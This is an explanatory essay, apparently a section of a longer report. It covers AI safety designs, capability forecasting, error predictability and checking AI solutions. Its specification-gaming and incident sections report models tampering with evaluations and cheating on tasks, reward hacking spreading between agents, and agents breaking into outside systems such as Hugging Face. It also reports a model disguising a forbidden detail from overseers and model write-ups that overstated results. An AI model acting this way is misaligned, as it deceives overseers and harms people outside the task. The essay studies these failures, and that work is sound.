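Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who worked on both Cohen's paper and Dalrymple's, has proposed a system called *Scientist AI* that does not pursue goals in the world. He and his colleagues describe its two components in a 2025 paper. One generates theories that would explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

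The designers want the system only to estimate what is true, not to bring about any outcome, so that it has no reason to deceive people or protect itself. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI system's proposed action would do harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

How cautious the guardrail is depends on how it handles competing theories. Suppose the data give a 95% probability to a theory in which a new drug harms one patient in 1,000, and a 5% probability to a theory in which it harms half of them. The average risk is

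0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%. A guardrail that blocked only risks above 5% would let the drug through. Bengio, Cohen and others worked out a more cautious approach mathematically in a 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* It searches for the most worrying theory that is still plausible. If 5% counts as plausible, the guardrail uses the 50% figure and blocks the drug until better data rule that theory out. The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers, and exact calculations over all theories are far too slow for a real computer.

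A system that only answers questions can still produce unforeseen solutions. It might suggest an explanation of a disease that no doctor had considered, and doctors could test it before treating anyone. But it is easy to turn such a system into one that acts. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and connect the answers to a program that carries them out. Bengio and his colleagues recognize that people could build an agent from a Scientist AI. Answers can also change the world without such a program. For example, a trusted forecast that a bank will fail may cause its customers to withdraw their money.

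### MONA

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method changes how an AI system learns but still lets it act.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step according to everything that follows from it. If an odd first step leads to a high reward ten steps later, training strengthens it, even if nobody understands why it worked. Under MONA, the credit for a step is its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step looks for the future, and later results do not count. The system can still take part in long plans, but only because the overseer can see why each step is useful.

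The researchers compared the two methods in three environments.

- *Writing code.* A language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the overseer judged the tests themselves, and the model had no reason to make them easy.
- *Reviewing loans.* A model prepared information about a loan applicant and then made a decision. The designers did not want it to use a sensitive detail that would have helped it earn rewards. Ordinary training taught it to smuggle the detail through to the second step in a disguised form, while MONA did not.
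- *Moving boxes.* A simulated agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, but a camera was supposed to stop it after one. Under ordinary training it learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more. Under MONA it pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

The results show that MONA can prevent a system from learning harmful plans that take several steps, even when the overseer would not have detected them. But the test environments are small, and two of them have only two steps. MONA also doesn't stop a system from exploiting a flaw in the reward within a single step. It would stop protecting against multi-step plans if overseers approved whatever had led to high rewards before, because their approval would bring the later results back into training.

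MONA can prevent an AI from learning the kind of solutions described in the argument's first premise. If the commentators who mistook move 37 for a blunder had overseen AlphaGo's training, their disapproval would have taught it not to play such moves. The loss is small in work where people can recognize a good step that they would not have thought of, but much larger where a step makes sense only once its results are known.

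### Keeping three abilities apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that nobody build AI that combines high degrees of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). He thinks people can govern systems that have only one or two of these to a high degree. He calls such systems "Tool AI" and expects them to deliver most of what people want from AI, including medical and scientific advances.

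This rule leaves room for many unforeseen solutions. AlphaGo was highly intelligent but only at one game, so its surprising moves in Seoul would not have broken the rule. A driverless car is also allowed, because it is autonomous but can only drive. A general system could suggest a plan that no engineer had considered, as long as a person decided whether to carry it out. People would have to do without systems that do an expert's whole job unsupervised, which Aguirre thinks technology companies most want to sell.

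Without a proof or numerical bound, the proposal relies on keeping failures within one area or under human supervision. These limits are hard to maintain because a programmer can give a general chatbot autonomy by running it in a loop and letting it use other software. In March 2025, Aguirre described existing systems as lacking at least one of the three properties. By May 2026, Ammann could cite a test in which the general model Claude Opus 4.6, working autonomously, rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program. The testers estimated that this would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Any rule would have to set a threshold for each property, and companies have an incentive to stay just below it.

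### Predictability before performance

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. They want people to be able to anticipate whatever matters about a system's use, such as whether an answer will be correct or an action safe, before they rely on it. This goal is broader than predicting the system's exact actions.

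Someone might prefer a less accurate AI system if its errors are predictable. For example, one system processes 100 insurance claims and gets 90 right, but nobody can tell which 10 are wrong. Another gets 80 right, and the 20 it gets wrong are the handwritten ones. A company can give the handwritten claims to a clerk and let the second system handle the rest. With the first system, the company must check all 100 claims or accept 10 mistakes.

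The predictions could come from people, from the system's own confidence estimate, or from a separate program trained on the system's past successes and failures. None of these requires designers to make the system simpler, and an unforeseen solution is acceptable as long as people can tell beforehand that it will probably work. The approach is less reliable when conditions change, because a predictor trained on typed and handwritten claims may be unable to predict how the system will handle photographs. It also gives probabilities, so it suits insurance claims better than decisions where one error would be catastrophic.

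### The competitor who builds the unrestricted version

Nearly all of these designs require giving something up, and a company that adopts one may lose to a company that does not. Vinge made this objection in 1993. Aguirre agrees that companies and countries are racing because each expects intelligence to bring power. He replies in part that they are mistaken about their own interests, since a system that combined all three abilities would take power from its owners, but this argument will not persuade anyone who expects to stay in control.

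His other reply is that governments can change the incentives. He would cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI systems, and enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips. Only a handful of companies make the specialized hardware, which makes enforcement more practical. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three abilities, and protect developers of more limited systems from that liability. An unrestricted system may be profitable for its maker because other people bear the risk, and strict liability would shift some of that risk to the maker. But it deters only companies that could pay for the harm, and the caps need agreement among rival countries. ARIA's experience with the gatekeeper suggests that such agreement is hard to get in time.

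Dalrymple and colleagues hope to make safety cheaper. A company has to pay for thorough testing of every new system, but it could reuse a good specification and verifier. The first user would bear most of the cost, so later users would have less reason to cut corners. Dalrymple has since added that AI companies may want verification tools for their own purposes. A model that learns to program by passing tests can find ways to pass them without writing correct code. A proof has to cover every case, so it provides a training signal that is much harder to exploit. For programming, the more predictable method might therefore also produce the more capable system.

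Some safeguards also work without the competitor's cooperation. A verified firewall around a power station gives the same protection whether the attacker's AI is a quantilizer or an unrestricted system, because the proof covers every message either could send. It protects only against attacks that arrive through the firewall, so an AI that persuaded an employee to open a door would get past it.

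## Do AI systems surprise their users more as they become more capable?

Restricting an AI system is worth the trouble only if it would otherwise do things its users did not expect. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, which implies that restrictions become more necessary with every new model. Other researchers' measurements suggest that surprise rises with capability in some respects and falls in others, and that a system's training and task often matter more than its capability.

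### Forecasting how capable AI will be

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He also expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025.

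Both of Todd's guesses were higher than most people's. He found that the general public and "superforecasters", the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

Part of the surprise comes from how people read test scores. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In both cases the odds of a correct answer roughly double. If the odds doubled every two months, a score of 2% would take eight months to reach 25% and only eight more to reach 84%. The improvement is steady, but anyone counting percentage points would think it had suddenly sped up.

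The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and progress on it looks much more regular. Since September 2024, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year in nearly a straight line. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month. Adding 14 points a year gives about 161 for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The two figures agree partly because Epoch AI calculated the yearly rate from models like these.

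Forecasting was harder in 2024 because the pace had only just changed. Epoch AI estimates that the pace was about 8 points a year until around April 2024. Extending that pace from o1-mini would have given a forecast of only about 151 by June 2026.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median guess for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

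Overconfidence explains some of the misses. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Revising a forecast often helps, but not for long. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, published predictions in mid-January, and by early March its prediction of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too cautious.

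These errors show that capability grew faster than people expected, but not that more capable systems are harder to predict. A person can be surprised by what a new model is able to do and still know what it will do when asked.

### Predicting which answers will be wrong

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues studied how well people can predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. They compared older and newer models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The newer models answered more questions correctly, and they did better on questions people find easy than on harder ones. But they still made mistakes on easy questions, so users could not identify a set of simple tasks on which the models were always right.

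The newer models also left fewer questions unanswered. They tended to give a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have avoided the question, and people who checked the answers often overlooked the errors. In this respect, the more capable models surprised their users more. However, those models are long obsolete, and developers can train a model to reply that it does not know.

In 2025 some of the same researchers showed that success on a single question can be fairly predictable. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they rated questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question demands, and tested 15 models on 63 tasks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. A program given only a question's ratings predicted a model's success more accurately than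 programs given the question's text, especially on tasks unlike those it was trained on. In this method a stronger model has higher ability levels, which does not in itself make its success harder to predict.

On average, better systems surprise their users less. If one system answers 60% of questions correctly and another answers 97%, an error by the weaker system carries about 1.3 bits of surprise, and an error by the stronger one carries about 5.1. But the stronger system makes so few errors that its average surprise per question is only 0.19 bits, compared with 0.97 for the weaker one. Its users will be surprised less often, though they will probably be less prepared when it happens.

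A model can score high on single questions and still be quite inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

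Some of that fall comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only about 89% of the time. The same multiplication applies when a company has an AI agent carry out hundreds of simple steps in a row.

Kelly and colleagues also compared how often a model could solve a family at least once with how often it solved it consistently. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent. Nearly all the models they charted could solve almost every family at least once, so the best and worst differed mainly in reliability. The models with the highest single-try scores were also far more consistent than the weakest ones, which is the opposite of what the rule of thumb predicts.

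Models fail less often on ordinary questions than on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong and a failure would look absurd to a person. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A user who knows this can trust the same model more to read a contract than to interpret a photograph.

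### Systematic and random errors

A system that makes the same mistake every time is wrong but predictable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) therefore splits a model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its squared error is 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100, so its squared error is also 100. The share of error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

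The paper's title comes from a 2023 theory by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that as entities become more intelligent, their behavior tends to become less coherent and harder to describe as the pursuit of a single goal. The paper's experiments partly support this. Among leading models, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in a simplified artificial task, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew.

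Random error can shrink even as it makes up a larger share of a model's total error. If a bigger model cuts its squared bias from 36 to 4 and its variance from 36 to 12, its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 75%. But its answers scatter much less, and its total error falls from 72 to 16. Its users would be surprised less often, though a larger share of the remaining surprises would be random.

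Random errors are also easier to catch than systematic ones. A user can ask the same question five times and distrust the answer if the replies disagree, but this check misses a systematic error because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

These results count both for and against the argument from unforeseen solutions. Random blunders are not solutions, so an AI system that fails mostly at random is less likely to pursue a harmful plan consistently. But incoherence on long tasks is also evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that results become easier to predict as systems get smarter. A chess engine's victory is predictable because beating a person is well within its abilities. But people tend to give more capable AI systems longer and harder jobs, whose results may stay uncertain however much the systems improve.

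### Meeting the letter of a task

Specification gaming, which Carey saw in his simulated tasks, is closer to what the argument describes. The system reaches its stated goal in a way its users had not considered. Researchers began to collect examples systematically in 2018. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, gathered anecdotes from people who breed programs by artificial evolution. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind started a public list, which had about 60 entries by 2020.

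In one anecdote, programs competed at a kind of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program won by making moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board. In another well-known case, a boat-racing game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program playing it went round in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

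These programs were far weaker than today's language models, so specification gaming does not require much capability. The collections cannot show whether gaming becomes more common as systems improve, because people who collect anecdotes keep the striking ones and leave out the times when nothing odd happened.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained simulated agents of varying ability on nine flawed goals to see how ability affected their behavior. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed goal and lower on what the designers wanted. In a traffic simulation where the stated goal was a high average speed, a larger neural network learned to hold up the cars waiting to join the highway so that the traffic already on it could move fast. Sometimes a modest increase in ability changed an agent's behavior abruptly,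 which would make the change hard to predict from weaker versions.

Language models at first seemed to follow the same pattern. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the nonprofit Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted to tamper with the game in 36% of its 123 runs. The newer and more capable o3 tampered with it in 88% of runs and never won fairly.

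In both experiments, the flaw in the task stayed the same while the agents' ability increased. This is good evidence that capability can increase specification gaming if nothing else changes, since a system that is better at reaching stated goals will also be better at reaching badly stated ones. But AI companies also change how they train their models.

### Cheating rates and capability

By 2026 the link with capability was much weaker. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network and set rules about what they could attack. It counted a run as cheating if the model broke those rules or went outside the task to reach the goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs, with no clear trend as capability increased.

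The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs for each model. Four of the five models also have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Capabilities index | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 12.6% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. The difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 is probably real, though the two are almost equally capable. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, not just its capability, substantially affect how much it cheats. But the four models cover only about five points of the index, so the test could have missed a gradual trend.

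AISI's figures are also lower bounds, because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models was little help, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

More recent tests found much larger differences. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for 20 models it had tested as agents on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This met the request, but in a way no reasonable user would have wanted.

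Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the cheating rates for four recent models from OpenAI and Google. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds the rates for Anthropic's models and for the two models that cheated most.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
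| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable publicly available models, yet it had the lowest cheating rate in this table. If cheating depended only on capability and increased with it, GPT-6.2 Astra should have had one of the highest rates. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters more than capability. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August that also suggests training matters, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other situations.

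Models from the same company can also differ widely. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. All of these rates are a less reliable guide to a model's later behavior if the model suspected it was being tested.

A company's newer models do not always behave better than its older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Astra took unauthorized actions more often than previous OpenAI models.

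### The same model in different surroundings

How often a model cheats also depends on what people tell it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models had no instruction against cheating, they cheated in 37.1% of their successful runs. When the instructions spelled out what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after some of the warnings.

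Cheating also makes capability harder to measure. In Kouremetis's tests without the instruction, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have overestimated the models' abilities and been surprised when they failed at similar work where cheating was impossible.

Other AI agents can have an even larger effect than instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

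After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

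The same model can cheat rarely or nearly always, depending on what it has just seen. A company that finds an agent almost never cheats when tested alone has learned little about how hundreds of copies will behave together. This kind of surprise comes from how the agents interact rather than from any one agent's intelligence, much as Perrow argued that accidents come from interactions between parts.

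The difficulty of the task also matters. Palisade's models faced an opponent they could not beat. AISI once set up an evaluation incorrectly, leaving it with no honest solution, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. On a fixed set of tasks, a more capable model may cheat less simply because it can succeed honestly more often. But people also give more capable models harder tasks, and the models will not find an honest solution to some of them.

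### The incidents of 2026

Some of the surprises in 2026 happened outside tests. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic left supposedly secure internal environments and broke into outside companies' systems. In July, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In a British safety evaluation, agents running both companies' models also took unauthorized actions online, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

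The Hugging Face case is a clear example of a harmful unforeseen solution. The agents were pursuing their assigned goal, a good score, and found a way to get it that their developer had not planned for and would have rejected. This required capability, because a weaker model might have tried the same thing and failed. But GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of cheating suggests that a capable model won't necessarily behave this way often.

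Nobody can tell from lists of incidents whether agents are misbehaving more often. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived people. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from users, which a language model sorted and nobody has verified. About 43% concern agents that did more than the user had asked, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Neither list records how many tasks agents completed without trouble. If agents consistently misbehaved in one task out of 10,000, the number of incidents would grow from about 100 to about 10,000 as the number of tasks grew from a million to a hundred million.

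A model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more damaging. If a new model cheats a tenth as often as the old one, but each case does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage is ten times as great.

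## Can an unforeseen solution be checked before it is used?

An AI system can produce unforeseen solutions every day without harming its users if someone checks each solution before using it. This works only if people can judge solutions they could not have found themselves. Premise 3 is that nobody can rule out harm from a solution nobody anticipated, which assumes that people cannot judge such solutions.

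### Finding and checking

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The obvious method is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn. Every division leaves a remainder until the 23rd prime, 83, which goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone given the answer can check it with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. The difference in effort between finding an answer and checking it grows with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but recovering them from their product by trial division would take longer than the age of the universe.

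A person can reject a wrong answer without having anticipated 83 and 97, and without knowing how the machine found its answer or whether the machine is honest. So if "in advance" means before use, a solution that nobody anticipated can still be ruled out in advance. Undecidability is no obstacle here, because there is only one case to check.

Factoring is an unusually easy case. The condition "the product is 8,051" covers everything the person wanted, and the answer itself proves that such numbers exist. It is often harder to confirm that something does *not* exist, as the claim "this plan will harm nobody" requires.

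The 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, illustrates the difference between checking a yes and checking a no. If the list contains −9, 2 and 7, adding them confirms that the answer is yes. To confirm a no without repeating the search, a checker needs further evidence. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, cite a proof that such evidence always exists and that a program can check it in about *n*^1.5 steps for a list of *n* numbers. For 1,000 numbers that is roughly 32,000 steps, compared with a million for the textbook search. But for a basic problem in logic, which asks whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables makes a formula true, no known method that avoids randomness confirms a no faster than the best search. So a claim that no harm exists may or may not come with evidence that is quick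 to check.

### Mathematical results from 2026

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A rule's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo the first, so two different inputs never give the same output.

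The counterexample is a rule that takes three numbers and returns three numbers. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it turns (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) into the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Much of the check is school arithmetic. For example, the third number in the output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. For the second input, where *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2, this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

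In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the rule was much harder. By his count, the determinant is constant only if 1,299 equations all hold, while a general polynomial of the same degree has 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a rule.

People could confirm the counterexample before they understood why it worked. Tao describes an explanation that came later. A cubic expression that is the product of three different linear factors can be split into one linear and one quadratic factor in three ways. A rule that multiplies a linear factor by a quadratic one can therefore give the same output for three different inputs, and the counterexample is a carefully chosen slice of that rule. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation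 of why this particular slice works. But people could learn most of what had looked like a miracle, whereas David Manheim had been unsure whether they could do so with move 37.

The unit distance conjecture had no such short counterexample. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he came to believe that the number grows barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that for some arrangements the number is at least *n*^(1+δ), where δ is a fixed number above zero. In a simplified version of the proof, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so nobody could confirm the result by drawing points and counting pairs, and someone had to read the proof instead.

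Nine mathematicians checked a model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and published a shorter version that they had verified themselves in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Daniel Litt, wrote that it did not take him long to convince himself that the model's solution was correct. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had once looked for a counterexample and made no progress.

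Others in the group were more cautious about what would happen next time. Victor Wang thought the checking went smoothly because a complete argument fits in a few pages. He thought people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that this success does not show how often AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

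Even the topic of the work that Alman and Vassilevska Williams published in October was unforeseen. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security relied on a certain problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, with no human input. The same method works for 3SUM and for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Researchers had assumed that no algorithm could reduce the exponents in the standard running times for these two problems, *n*² and *n*³, even slightly. The new exponents, 1.9992 and 2.9995, refute both assumptions. For a list of a million numbers, the improvement for 3SUM would cut the number of steps by only about 1%, and the algorithm's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that.

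Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the algorithm, strengthened it and found further uses for it. Their work established that the algorithm is correct, but it could not rule out that publishing it would harm people who had relied on the old assumptions, because that depends on what people do with the result.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from what came before. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle. A small core of the program, called the *kernel*, compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The kernel only has to check the steps, not find them, so people can rely on its result without trusting whoever wrote the proof.

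This answers much of Wood's worry, because persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel. It also helps with Wang's, since a program checks a long argument as thoroughly as a short one. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used Isabelle to confirm Alpöge's rule in an entry dated the day he announced it. Lean versions appeared the same day. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams finished writing, Anthropic used an internal model to certify their main results in Lean.

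A Lean proof may still rely on assumptions that Lean has not checked. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the unit distance disproof that is 14,831 lines long but assumes two older theorems without proving them. The researchers compared their formal statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. If someone formalized the unit distance result but forgot to require that δ be above zero, δ could be −1. Then *n*^(1+δ) is 1, and the theorem is only that some arrangements contain at least one pair of points a unit apart. The kernel would accept a proof of this in a few lines. If the formal version let points coincide, the kernel would also accept a proof that put half of the *n* points on one spot and half on another spot one unit away, which gives *n*²/4 pairs, far more than Erdős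 thought possible.

A careful reader could catch either mistake, and the statement is much shorter than the proof. With a proof checker, a person needs to read only the theorem, the definitions it uses and any assumptions, instead of following thousands of lines of proof. This is usually enough in mathematics, because mathematicians agree closely on what the statement should be.

### A hospital schedule that passes every check

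In other fields, people may not know how to state everything they want. Imagine a hospital whose managers ask an AI system for a nursing schedule for ten wards, with as little overtime as possible. They set three conditions:

- Every shift on every ward has at least four nurses, including a senior one.
- No nurse works more than 40 hours a week.
- Every nurse has at least 11 hours off between shifts.

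The system finds a schedule with no overtime, which the managers had thought impossible. It treats the nurses as a single pool and sends each one wherever there is a gap, so hardly anyone works on the same ward two days in a row. A simple program confirms within a second that the schedule meets all the conditions, and a proof checker could certify it.

But some patients get worse slowly. A nurse who saw a patient yesterday may notice that he is a little more confused today, while a nurse who has never met him has nothing to compare. Suppose that a returning nurse has a 50% chance of noticing the decline each day and a new nurse has a 10% chance. If the patient declines for three days, the chance that nobody notices is

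- 0.5³ = 12.5% if the same nurse returns each day
- 0.9³ ≈ 73% if there is a new nurse each day.

The managers had not listed continuity of care because, under the old schedule, nurses stayed on their own wards out of habit. People's solutions tend to meet many unwritten conditions because people mostly adapt what worked before. A system that searches from scratch has to meet only the listed conditions, so an unforeseen solution is especially likely to break the unwritten ones.

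Once the managers discover the problem, they can add a rule about continuity. The next schedule will follow that rule but might put the only two nurses who can run the dialysis machine on the same shift. This is specification gaming, which can happen without any part of the system trying to cheat. A guaranteed safe design would not have prevented the first schedule either, unless its safety specification had included continuity.

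A check against a list covers only the harms someone wrote down. People can sometimes recognize a harm they did not list, and an experienced nurse might have objected to the schedule at once. But she would have had to look at it closely, because the harm is hard to see in hundreds of rows of shifts that are each reasonable.

### When checking takes experts or time

Some work can't be checked against a list of conditions and has to be judged by people who know the subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers about AI to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

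The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One agent tried only a few of the many possible signals inside a model, had no success, and concluded that no useful signals existed. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

The graders caught these faults before anyone relied on the papers, but the check took a lot of expert work. The graders had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because such reviews take experts days. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. A question that no person has worked on may have no graders this well prepared.

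An AI system's own report is a poor substitute for an expert. Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had developed and the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and that the models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI detected the exaggeration because it could measure how well each method worked, but someone who had only the write-ups could easily have believed them.

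Even when people are well able to check a solution, they may not have time to do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

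| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

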